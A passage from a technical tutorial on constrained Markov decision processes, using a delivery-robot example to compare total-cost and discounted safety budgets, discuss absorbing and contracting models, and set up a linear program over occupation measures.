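where the terms stand for "wait", "fast" and "careful". Its only solution is $v = 1.82$, the cost of "always fast". The model is no longer absorbing. A robot that waits with probability $q$ at each step and otherwise goes fast takes $1.82/(1-q)$ steps on average, or 182 when $q = 0.99$. But every wait adds to the cost, so the optimal policy never waits. Even a 1% chance of waiting for ever would make the expected total infinite.

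Now suppose that waiting is free. "Always wait" has a total cost of 0, the condition on improper policies fails, and the equation becomes

$$v = \min\{v,\; 1 + 0.45v,\; 1 + 0.899v\}.$$

Every number up to 1.82 solves the equation. Repeated updates stay at 0 if they start from 0, stay at 1 if they start from 1, and fall towards 1.82 if they start from 5. Always waiting achieves the lowest total cost, which is 0. Like giving up, waiting never fails, so no failure budget rules it out. If the robot waits with probability $q$, its total cost is 1.82 for every $q$ below 1 and jumps to 0 at $q = 1$. This jump causes trouble for learning methods that change a policy gradually.

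With several costs, an improper policy causes no problem if its total is infinite in the objective or in any constrained cost. An infinite objective makes it worse than every policy with a finite objective, and an infinite constrained cost puts it over budget. For example, if waiting takes no time but drains 0.1 units of charge per step, any finite battery budget rules out waiting forever.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* requires every immediate cost to be strictly positive, instead of assuming that particular policies end. If a cost is at least $c_{\min} > 0$ on every step, a policy with an expected total cost of $C$ lasts at most $C/c_{\min}$ steps on average. In the robot's basic model, for example, each step has a failure cost of at least 0.001, so any policy within the budget of 0.05 takes at most 50 steps on average. The "wait" action has a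 failure cost of 0, which removes this guarantee.

### Finite totals and certain endings

A finite total doesn't prove that an episode ends, because a policy can wait for ever in zero-cost recurrent states. Lee and Ryu show that the formula $(I-Q)^{-1}c$ still gives the right total if $Q$ contains only the transitions among transient states. Zero-cost recurrent states affect the total in the same way as labelled end states, so the modeller should find them and decide how to classify them.

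Wagner and colleagues use a related quantity, the transient time, which is the longest expected time to reach a state that is recurrent under the policy, over all stationary deterministic policies and starting states. It is finite in every finite model, whether or not episodes end. Under "always wait", the expected time from the working state is 0 because that state is already recurrent.

Free waiting can do harm even when the best policy never waits. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and steps have zero cost. "Always careful" earns 0.99 on average, and so does waiting once before going carefully. "Wait" and "careful" are therefore equally good first moves, and a policy that always picks one of the best-rated actions may choose "wait" every time and earn nothing. Lee and Ryu give an example of this kind and conclude that methods based on rating actions can fail to produce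 an optimal policy even when the ratings are accurate.

Conversely, an episode can be certain to end and still have an infinite expected length. Let the robot draw a number $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ with probability $2^{-k}$, wait for $2^k$ steps and then go fast until the episode ends. It always finishes, but its expected waiting time is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1}{4} \times 4 + \frac{1}{8} \times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty.$$

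This policy's actions must depend on how long it has waited. A stationary policy in a finite model can't behave this way, because if it is proper from every state, all the working states are transient, the spectral radius of $Q$ is below 1, and the expected episode length is finite.

### Infinite models

Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015) distinguish transient, absorbing and contracting models in *Trading Safety Versus Performance* and note that the three are equivalent when the state space is finite. They differ in infinite models. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, together with two further classes that Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) define in *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures*. All sums over $s'$ run over working states.

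| Model | Defining condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | $\sum_{t} \Pr_\pi(s_t = s) < \infty$ for every policy $\pi$ and working state $s$ | Finite expected visits to each state |
| Absorbing | $\sum_{t} \Pr_\pi(T > t) < \infty$ for every policy $\pi$ | Finite expected length |
| Uniformly absorbing | $\lim_{n\to\infty} \sup_\pi \sum_{t \ge n} \Pr_\pi(T > t) = 0$ | One cut-off time suits all policies |
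| With a uniform Lyapunov function $\mu \ge 1$ | $1 + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\mu(s') \le \mu(s)$ for all $s, a$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mu(s_t); T > t] \to 0$ for every stationary deterministic $\pi$ | Uniform absorption from every starting state, with expected length at most $\mu(s)$ |
| Contracting, with weights $\mu \ge 1$ and $\beta < 1$ | $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\mu(s') \le \beta\mu(s)$ for all $s, a$ | Long episodes become geometrically rare |

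A model of a robot driving along an endless straight road is transient but not absorbing, because the robot passes each point once and never arrives. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau note that in an absorbing model, the expected episode lengths under all policies have a common upper bound. Without such a bound, for each $k$ some policy would have an expected length of at least $4^k$. Choosing the $k$-th of these policies with probability $2^{-k}$ would then give an infinite expected length, contradicting the assumption that every policy's expected length is finite.

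A common bound on the length still leaves open when the steps occur. Suppose that on the first step the decision-maker chooses a whole number $n$. With probability $1/n$ the episode continues for $n$ more steps, and otherwise it ends. The expected length is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n} \times n = 2$$

for every $n$, so the model is absorbing. But the expected number of steps from time $m \ge 1$ onwards is $(n + 1 - m)/n$ for any $n \ge m$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With $n = 10{,}000$, for instance, 0.99 expected steps lie beyond time 100. Whatever cut-off a designer picks, some policy has nearly one whole expected step beyond it.

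In a uniformly absorbing model, by contrast, there is a cut-off after which the expected number of steps is below, say, 0.01 for every policy. A simulation that stops there is nearly correct for all policies, provided that costs per step are bounded. In the choose-$n$ model, a thousand simulated episodes with $n$ equal to a million would almost certainly all last one step, giving an estimated expected length of 1.

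The choose-$n$ model has infinitely many actions in one state, but the same problem can arise with only two actions. In an example by Piunovskiy and Zhang, the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the episode starts in state 1. "Climb" ends the episode with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves up one state. "Stay" ends it with probability $2^{-x}$ in state $x$ and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. A policy that climbs ten times and then stays has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching state 11, where it spends 2,048 steps on average. The expected number of steps after time 10 is therefore 2. Similarly, a policy that climbs $k$ times and then stays has 2 expected steps after time $k$.

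The longer a policy climbs before staying, the closer the expected episode length comes to 4. No policy reaches 4, and climbing forever gives only 2. No policy therefore maximizes the expected length, so finite totals alone don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Further remarks on absorbing Markov decision processes*, report that under standard continuity conditions an absorbing model is uniformly absorbing if and only if its set of occupation measures is compact. An occupation measure gives the expected number of times a policy uses each state-action pair. Compactness of this set helps to show that optimal policies exist.

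In a model with finitely many states and actions, the bound $n/p$ already gives uniform absorption, because the probability of surviving $k$ blocks shrinks geometrically at the same rate for every policy. With infinitely many actions, uniform absorption can fail even if there is only one working state. Suppose the robot can choose any speed $a$ with $0 < a \le 1$, and each step ends the episode with probability $a$. Every constant speed gives a finite expected length of $1/a$. But a robot that sets its speed to 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on has a probability of 1/2 of never finishing. Requiring a positive minimum speed restores uniform absorption.

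### Lyapunov functions and contraction

A uniform Lyapunov function satisfies the same inequality as the certificate $w$, but here it covers infinitely many states. Suppose the robot has $x$ parcels to deliver and the episode ends when none are left. In each step the number of parcels falls by one with probability 0.5, rises by one with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays the same. It falls by 0.2 per step on average, so $\mu(x) = 5x$ satisfies the inequality with equality, and clearing $x$ parcels takes $5x$ steps on average.

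The requirement that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mu(s_t); T > t]$ shrink to zero excludes the climbing example. This expectation counts $\mu(s_t)$ only in episodes still running at time $t$. In the example, $\mu(x) = 2 + 2^x$ satisfies the inequality, but under "always climb" the expectation approaches 2 because the few surviving episodes are in states where $\mu$ is very large. The full definition also has a continuity condition, which holds automatically if each state has finitely many actions.

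A Lyapunov function shows that the expected episode length is finite from each starting state, but the expected length can still be infinite when the starting state is random. Piunovskiy and Zhang consider a model with no choices, in which state $x$ ends the episode with probability $2^{-x}$ per step and otherwise repeats. The function $\mu(x) = 2^x$ is a Lyapunov function for this model and equals the expected length from $x$. But if the episode starts in state $x$ with probability $0.4 \times 0.6^{x-1}$, the average of $2^x$ over the starting states is infinite. A designer can rule this out by checking that $\mu$ has a finite average over the starting distribution.

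The same model isn't contracting. A contraction factor $\beta$ would have to be at least $1 - 2^{-x}$ for every $x$, and no number below 1 is large enough. The parcel model is contracting, although not with the weights $5x$. With $\mu(x) = 1.3^x$, one step multiplies the expected weight by at most

$$\frac{0.5}{1.3} + 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1.3 = 0.975.$$

It follows that the probability of still having parcels after $t$ steps is at most $0.975^t \times 1.3^x$.

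If no policy lasts longer than $K$ steps on average from any state, the model is always contracting. Feinberg and Huang prove that some function $\mu$ between 1 and $K$ then satisfies the Lyapunov inequality, so

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\mu(s') \le \mu(s) - 1 \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mu(s).$$

For the basic robot, $K = 9.90$ gives a factor of 0.899. For the road and the lobby, $K = 5$ gives 0.8. Contraction also helps with solving the model. According to *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016), when all policies are proper in a finite shortest-path problem, a single set of weights makes every policy's cost update a contraction. Each update multiplies the largest weighted error by at most $\beta$. The weights are necessary because the largest unweighted error may not shrink. For example, the road's row of $Q$ sums to 1, so if both states have the same error,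 an update leaves the road's error unchanged.

Finally, even a short episode can have an infinite total if costs per step are unbounded. Suppose that each step ends the episode with probability 1/2 and that the cost starts at 1 and doubles with every step. The expected length is 2, but the expected total cost is $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$. Feinberg and Huang deal with this by letting costs grow only as fast as a weight function $V \ge 1$, and replacing the 1 in the Lyapunov inequality with $V(s)$:

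$$V(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\mu(s') \le \mu(s), \qquad V(s) \le \mu(s) \le K V(s).$$

If the cost grows by only 50% per step, $V$ can equal the cost, and $K = 4$ is enough. Each term of the expected total is then three quarters of the previous term, and the sum is 4.

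## Choosing between total cost and discounted cost

A designer who discounts costs can skip all of these checks, but solves a different problem. Discounting has the same effect as adding a chance that the episode stops early, after which no costs count.

### Discounting as random shutdown

Take any model and add a cost-free absorbing state called "off". After each step, the process moves to "off" with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise continues as before:

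$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, a) = \gamma P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \tilde P(\text{off} \mid s, a) = 1 - \gamma.$$

The cost at step $t$ now arises only if the process has survived $t$ chances of shutdown, which has probability $\gamma^t$ under every policy. The undiscounted total in the new model therefore equals the discounted total in the old one for every policy and every cost. The objective and the budgets both carry over, so Altman (1998) could treat discounted cost as a special case of total cost. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, add that the new model is uniformly absorbing, because the expected number of steps from step $n$ onwards is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy.

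Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to stopping the process with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, so a task that never ends by itself lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a discounted budget therefore applies to a robot that shuts down after 100 steps on average and has about a 50% chance of shutting down within 69. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) notes that its discounted safety value is exactly the probability that no violation occurs before this random end.

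Like the "give up" action, shutdown causes no harm and stops all running costs. Although a policy cannot make shutdown happen sooner, it can wait for it.

### How late failures drop out of the budget

Suppose each step of a long task finishes it with probability 0.001, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. Half of all episodes fail. The discounted failure cost is

$$\frac{0.001}{1 - 0.998\gamma},$$

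which is 8.3% for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 33% for $\gamma = 0.999$. The average episode lasts 500 steps, and most of the failures come after the imaginary shutdown.

The effect is even clearer with a single late failure. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a "constraint decay function", $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the first violation. If a policy is certain to fail at step 299 and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted failure cost is $0.99^{299}$, or 4.95%. The policy therefore satisfies a 5% budget even though it destroys the robot every time. The baselines in *SafeExplorer* use the same limit and discount factor.

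| Policy or task | Average steps | Failure probability | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1.82 | 9.09% | 9.02% | 9.08% |
| Always careful | 9.90 | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.98% |
| Long task | 500 | 50% | 8.3% | 33% |
| Certain failure at step 299 | 300 | 100% | 4.95% | 74% |

A larger discount factor only lengthens the delay needed to exploit the loophole. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a policy that is certain to fail still meets the 5% budget if it delays failure until step 2,995.

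A policy can therefore lower its discounted failure cost by delaying failures instead of preventing them. A robot that waits for 59 steps and then always goes fast has a discounted failure cost of 4.98%, but it fails in 9.1% of its episodes. The optimal policy in the basic problem wouldn't do this, because each wait costs as much as a step of driving. If waiting costs little, however, it can be the lowest-cost way to meet the budget. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* reports this kind of behaviour in a 2021 algorithm that combines a discounted cost with a requirement to reach a target. The algorithm completes its task but postpones entering risky regions.

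Discounting can also make it optimal never to finish. Suppose the robot can wait forever at a cost of 1 per step, or take a safe road of 80 steps at a cost of 2 per step. The road costs 160 in total and waiting costs infinitely much. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, waiting forever costs only 100, while the road costs

$$2 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{80}}{0.01} = 110.$$

The discounted optimum is to stay at the depot. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes this pitfall, in which a policy that cycles forever costs less than the best policy that is sure to reach the goal.

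In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which discounting makes a planner miss its goal. They object that the discount factor usually has little engineering meaning, and prefer to minimise the true cost, such as time or energy, until the task terminates. Their analysis concerns deterministic models, but the waiting robot example shows that the objection doesn't depend on randomness.

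### When the difference is small

For short episodes the two criteria nearly agree, and a simple bound tells how nearly. Let every cost lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and write $C_\gamma(\pi)$ for the discounted total. The two totals differ by

$$C(\pi) - C_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (1-\gamma^t)\, c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma^t$ equals $(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{t-1})$, which is at most $(1-\gamma)t$. Since $0 + 1 + \cdots + (T-1) = T(T-1)/2$,

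$$0 \le C(\pi) - C_\gamma(\pi) \le (1-\gamma)\, c_{\max}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[T(T-1)]}{2}.$$

Under "always careful", each step ends the episode with probability 0.101, so $\mathbb{E}[T(T-1)]/2 = 0.899/0.101^2 = 88.1$. The failure cost is 0.001 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $0.01 \times 0.001 \times 88.1$, or 0.088 percentage points. The true difference is 0.081 points, because discounting lowers the failure cost from 0.99% to 0.91%.

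The bound depends on the average of $T^2$ as well as that of $T$, so a few very long episodes can matter a great deal. If no policy lasts longer than $K$ steps on average from any state, a designer can avoid calculating $\mathbb{E}[T(T-1)]$. At each later step that the episode reaches, the expected remaining time is at most $K$, and adding these remaining times up gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[T(T-1)]}{2} = \sum_{u=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\max(T-u,\, 0)] \le K(K-1).$$

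For the basic robot, $K = 9.90$ again gives 88.1. For the long task, $K = 500$ gives 249,500, and the bound with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 250 percentage points, which is useless. A bound of one point would require $\gamma$ to be at least 0.99996.

Even a small difference between discounted and total cost can put a policy over its budget. If the robot must keep its discounted failure cost within 5% with $\gamma = 0.99$, its best stationary policy goes fast with probability 0.168 at each step. That policy fails in 5.2% of episodes. The bound on the excess is 1.3 percentage points, compared with the true 0.2, because it applies the higher rate for "fast" to every step.

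A strict enough discounted budget can guarantee that a policy also meets the intended undiscounted budget. If no episode can last more than $N$ steps and each failure counts once, the discounted failure cost is at least $\gamma^{N-1}$ times the failure probability. With a limit of 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a discounted budget of $0.99^{19} \times 5\% = 4.13\%$ keeps the failure probability within 5%. However, this budget also rules out some acceptable policies, such as one that fails in 4.5% of episodes, always on the first step. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on a suitable cumulative cost can imply a limit on the failure probability without being equivalent to it.

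A similar result holds for an objective that penalises bad outcomes more heavily by averaging an exponential function of the total reward. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) study this objective in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. They assume that rewards are non-negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every stationary policy is proper. The discounted and undiscounted values then differ by at most $1-\gamma$ times a bound on the expected time to absorption.

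*Policy Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) finds the same slow improvement, with the error shrinking only in inverse proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and makes it shrink faster by stacking several copies of the discounted model. A shutdown in one copy moves the process to the next, and a shutdown in the last copy ends the episode at a fixed terminal cost. The error then falls exponentially with the number of copies. For "always careful" with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no terminal cost, one copy omits 8.2% of the total, two omit 0.7% and three omit 0.05%. The policy may change from copy to copy, so using it requires keeping track of the imaginary shutdowns.

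### What discounting offers

Discounting is convenient because it bounds the total cost. If costs are at most $c_{\max}$ per step, the discounted total is at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, even if the process gets trapped and never reaches a terminal state. Chow and colleagues assume an upper bound on the time to reach the terminal state, and remark that discounting would let them relax this assumption.

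Discounting also makes the standard calculation stable. If two estimates of the remaining cost differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ after one discounted update, because the immediate costs cancel. The update is a contraction without special weights, so its equation has exactly one bounded solution. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* notes that in undiscounted shortest-path problems, convergence follows from a contraction only when all policies are proper.

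This advantage shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Reducing an error by a factor of 1,000 is guaranteed after 688 updates with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only after 6,905 with $\gamma = 0.999$. The robot's undiscounted update multiplies errors by 0.899, so 65 updates are enough for the same reduction. Discounting helps most in models where some policies take very long to finish or never do, but it also distorts the answer most in those models.

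A unique solution may also be the wrong one. When waiting is free, the robot's undiscounted optimality equation has infinitely many solutions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it becomes

$$v = \min\{0.99v,\; 1 + 0.4455v,\; 1 + 0.89v\},$$

and its only solution is $v = 0$, which still recommends waiting forever.

Discounting works better when the robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and steps have zero cost. Without discounting, "wait" and "careful" are equally good first moves in this case. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going carefully at once is worth 0.909 and waiting first is worth 0.900, which breaks the tie. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the value of reaching a safe set of states, which favors early arrival and gives an equation with a unique bounded solution. For a fixed policy, discounting doesn't change which states have some chance of success.

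A fixed horizon can provide stability without discounting. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) needs no discount factor because it works over a bounded number of steps. It keeps discounting as an option because a discounted value gives a denser learning signal and encourages the system to reach its goal sooner.

Discounting may also limit the effect of model errors, which accumulate over long predictions. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) learns treatment policies from past records and assigns a cost to states unlike those in the data. It argues that a discounted budget on this cost conservatively approximates a limit on the probability of any violation, if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough. The paper acknowledges that the part of its argument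 about model error is heuristic.

Finally, discounting is sometimes the correct model. Suppose an operator recalls the robot after any step with probability 0.01, for reasons unrelated to its work, and the recall is harmless. Then $\gamma = 0.99$ describes the situation exactly, and a discounted failure budget limits the true failure probability. This constant discount factor is no longer correct if recalls become more likely when the robot is in trouble, because the chance of a recall then depends on the state. Feinberg and Huang allow for this with a discount factor that varies with the state and action, which is equivalent to including the recall in the transition probabilities. Discounting also gives the wrong failure probability if another robot takes over the parcel after a recall, since that robot can still crash.

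Preferring later harm can also be legitimate if each step of delay gives engineers a chance to find and repair the fault. Discounted risk expresses this preference because, as Geibel and Wysotzki note, it gives more weight to error states in the near future. A designer who knows how quickly engineers would find and repair the fault can derive $\gamma$ from that rate.

### Combining the two criteria

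One compromise is to discount the objective but not the failure probability, though the best action may then depend on the time. Mestres and colleagues include this combination in their framework, with a fixed horizon that keeps all quantities finite.

Suppose a failure costs as much as 50 steps and is not discounted, while the time cost is discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$. At the start, the time saved outweighs the added risk, so the robot should go fast. By step 60, the time cost of a step has fallen to 55% of its original weight, while a failure keeps its full weight, so the robot should go carefully from then on. No stationary policy does both. If both costs had the same discount factor, their relative weights would never change.

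For this reason, Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their learning algorithm, which searches only stationary deterministic policies, may oscillate when the two factors differ. The algorithm maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the expected discounted reward, $\rho$ is the failure probability and $\xi$ is a weight. It starts with $\xi = 0$, which gives the policy with the least risk, and raises $\xi$ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

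Their compromise is to learn with the discounted risk and use the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising $\xi$. In a finite model, each learning stage then has an ordinary discounted objective and converges, while the risk limit still applies to the actual probability of failure. The algorithm has to keep two risk estimates for every state, which they consider a minor burden.

They tried this on a grid of 36 cells with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the errors. Each move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. The discount factor was 0.9 and the risk limit was 13%. Even the lowest-risk policy exceeded the limit from 11 cells, and the highest-value policy exceeded it from 13. Their original algorithm, which used undiscounted risk throughout, stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two that exceeded the limit from 11 cells.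 The version that learned with discounted risk produced the same policy. Since the original algorithm didn't oscillate either, this one small grid gives little evidence of how much the compromise helps.

The final check rejects policies that exceed the budget, but it can't make the policy optimal. With equal discount factors, the learning stage is equivalent to adding a penalty of $1/\xi$ for each failure. Like any failure penalty, it can therefore produce only two policies for the delivery robot, "always careful" and "always fast", and the check rejects "always fast".

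### From total cost to discounted cost

Every discounted model is a total-cost model that stops at a random time. Feinberg and Huang prove that, conversely, a total-cost model can be converted into an equivalent discounted model if no policy keeps the process running too long. The conversion, which they trace to Alan Hoffman and Arthur Veinott, is exact because it changes the costs and transition probabilities as well as the discount factor.

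The main condition is that no stationary policy lasts longer than $K$ steps on average from any state. As before, some function $\mu$ between 1 and $K$ then satisfies the Lyapunov inequality $\mu(s) \ge 1 + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\mu(s')$, with the sum over working states. Choose a discount factor $\beta$ with $(K-1)/K \le \beta < 1$, and set

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \frac{c(s,a)}{\mu(s)}, \qquad \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s')}{\beta\,\mu(s)}.$$

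Any remaining probability goes to an extra cost-free absorbing state. The Lyapunov inequality and the choice of $\beta$ ensure that the transition probabilities from each state sum to at most 1.

To see why this works, follow a path from $s_0$ to $s_t$. The factors $\mu(s')/\mu(s)$ cancel along the way and leave $\mu(s_t)/\mu(s_0)$. The factors $1/\beta$ cancel the discounting, and the division of the last cost by $\mu(s_t)$ cancels the numerator. Each expected cost is therefore its original value divided by $\mu(s_0)$, so

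$$v^\pi(s_0) = \mu(s_0)\,\tilde v^\pi(s_0).$$

In the example with the road and the lobby, the expected episode length is 5 from the road and 3 from the lobby, and these lengths can serve as $\mu$. With $K = 5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the new transition probabilities are:

| From | To road | To lobby | To extra state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Lobby | 0.521 | 0.313 | 0.167 |

The failure cost of a step in the lobby changes from 0.02 to $0.02/3$. Solving the discounted model gives a total of 0.008 from the road. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.04, which is the original model's failure probability of 4%. Discounting the original model by 0.8 without the other changes would give only 2%.

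Feinberg and Huang use the conversion for problems without constraints, but the identity holds for each policy and each cost separately. The designer can therefore convert a constrained problem with a fixed starting state in the same way, by also dividing each budget by $\mu(s_0)$. When the road is the starting state, a failure budget of 5% becomes a discounted budget of 1%.

Costs per step must also be bounded, or at least grow no faster than the weight function $V$ from the end of the previous section. Feinberg and Huang add compactness and continuity conditions to guarantee an optimal stationary policy in an infinite model. Their follow-up note, *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities* (2017), extends the result to models in which small changes in the state or action may change the probabilities of particular outcomes abruptly, but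 change the average of any bounded continuous function only slightly. Many inventory problems are of this kind.

A finite model meets all the conditions if no policy can go on forever. The conversion then lets us use solvers and running-time guarantees for discounted problems. For example, policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, needs at most on the order of $(m-n)K\log K$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of state-action pairs and $n$ the number of states. If the robot can wait, $K$ is infinite and the conversion cannot be used.

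### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on whether a failure at step 1,000 is as bad as one at step 1.

1. If a real interruption at a constant rate makes later failures impossible, or if delay has a known value, discount at that rate.
2. Otherwise, state the objective and the budgets as total costs and calculate $K$, the longest expected episode from any state. If $K$ is finite, solve the undiscounted problem directly or convert it.
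3. If the learning method requires a discount factor, choose $\gamma$ so that $(1-\gamma)\,c_{\max}K(K-1)$ is small compared with the budget, and subtract this amount from the budget. Accept a policy only by its undiscounted costs.
4. If $K$ is infinite, don't rely on discounting to repair the model, because it may make never finishing the cheapest option.

For the delivery robot, $K = 9.90$ and the failure cost is at most 0.05 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowance in the third step would be 4.4 percentage points, nearly the whole 5% budget. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is 0.44 points, so any policy with a discounted failure cost of at most 4.56% stays within the real budget.

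## Solving a known model with a linear program

A designer who knows the transition probabilities, and has checked that no policy can go on forever, can find the optimal policy with a linear program. The unknowns in the program are the expected numbers of times that the robot takes each action, because every total cost is linear in these numbers. Total costs need not be linear in the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions. For example, if the robot goes fast with probability $q$ at every step, it takes $1/(0.101 + 0.449q)$ steps on average, which isn't a linear function of $q$.

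### Occupation measures

The occupation measure of a policy $\pi$ gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the expected number of times that the policy takes $a$ in $s$ before absorption:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(T > t,\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a).$$

The sum of all these numbers is the expected length of the episode. To get the total of any cost, multiply each number by the cost of the corresponding step and add up:

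$$C_k(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

Not every set of numbers $x(s,a)$ can come from a policy, because visits have to fit together. Write $\eta(s)$ for the probability that the episode starts in $s$. Each visit to $s$ is either the start of the episode or the result of the previous step, so

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \eta(s) + \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every working state } s.$$

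These are the flow equations. In the earlier example with a road and a lobby, a robot that starts on the road spends 3 steps there and 2 in the lobby. The equation for the road is $3 = 1 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 2$, and the one for the lobby is $2 = 0 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 2$. Schmalz and Trevizan compare the equations to a network in which one unit of flow enters at the initial state and must reach the goals.

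For the delivery robot, write $x_f$ and $x_c$ for the expected numbers of fast and careful steps. There is only one working state, and its equation is $x_f + x_c = 1 + 0.45x_f + 0.899x_c$, or

$$0.55x_f + 0.101x_c = 1.$$

A fast step ends the episode with probability 0.55 and a careful step with probability 0.101, so the equation means that an episode ends exactly once.

### The program

The constrained problem is now

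$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x \ge 0} \quad & \sum_{s,a} c_0(s,a)\, x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_a x(s,a) - \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') = \eta(s) && \text{for every working state } s, \\
& \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\, x(s,a) \le d_k && \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.
\end{aligned}$$

A model with 10,000 working states and five actions in each gives a linear program with 50,000 unknowns and 10,000 equations. Each budget adds one inequality. A constrained stochastic shortest path problem has one more equation, which requires the expected number of arrivals at goals to equal 1.

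If no policy can keep within the budgets, the program has no solution, and a solver will report this. Minimising the constrained cost in place of the original objective then gives the smallest budget that a policy can meet. For the robot, this is 0.99%, the failure probability of "always careful".

### From visits back to a policy

A solution $x$ gives a stationary policy directly. In each state, the policy chooses actions in proportion to their expected numbers of uses:

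$$\sigma(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never visits the state, and any action will do.

The policy $\sigma$ should reproduce the visits from which it was calculated. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that it does in an absorbing model. Start with any policy $\pi$, which may remember the whole past, and let $x$ be its occupation measure. Let $y$ be the row vector of expected visits to the working states, $y(s) = \sum_a x(s,a)$, and let $Q_\sigma$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among these states under $\sigma$. The flow equations become $y = \eta + yQ_\sigma$. Substituting the right-hand side for $y$ again and again gives

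$$y = \eta\,(I + Q_\sigma + \cdots + Q_\sigma^{t-1}) + y\,Q_\sigma^t.$$

The first term on the right is the expected number of visits that $\sigma$ makes in its first $t$ steps. If the last term shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, $y$ is the expected total number of visits under $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ also chooses actions in the same proportions as $\pi$, it has the same occupation measure as $\pi$.

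The last term vanishes because otherwise $\sigma$ would have some chance of never finishing from a state that $\pi$ visits. A policy could then follow $\pi$ until a time when it might be in that state, then switch to $\sigma$. Its expected episode length would be infinite, which is impossible in an absorbing model.

It follows that the designer loses nothing by considering only stationary policies. The same calculation shows that in a finite model without traps, every solution of the flow equations belongs to a real policy. (If some policy can go on forever, there may also be phantom solutions, which belong to none.)

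Two policies with the same occupation measure can behave differently. Going fast once and carefully afterwards has the same expected totals as going fast with probability 0.183 at every step, but 6.0% of episodes last longer than 20 steps under the first policy and only 1.7% under the second. A constraint on the probability of a long episode could allow the second policy and rule out the first.

Stationary policies are also not sufficient when a budget applies to only part of the process. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which every feasible stationary policy earns nothing, while a policy with memory earns half the discount factor. It also proves that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard in such models, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

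### The robot's optimal policy

The robot's program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x_f,\, x_c \ge 0} \quad & x_f + x_c \\
\text{subject to} \quad & 0.55x_f + 0.101x_c = 1, \\
& 0.05x_f + 0.001x_c \le 0.05.
\end{aligned}$$

The equation gives $x_c = 9.90 - 5.45x_f$. Each fast step replaces 5.45 careful ones, so the expected episode length is $9.90 - 4.45x_f$, and the robot should take as many fast steps as the budget allows. The failure probability is $0.0099 + 0.0446x_f$, which reaches 0.05 at $x_f = 0.9$. The solution is therefore

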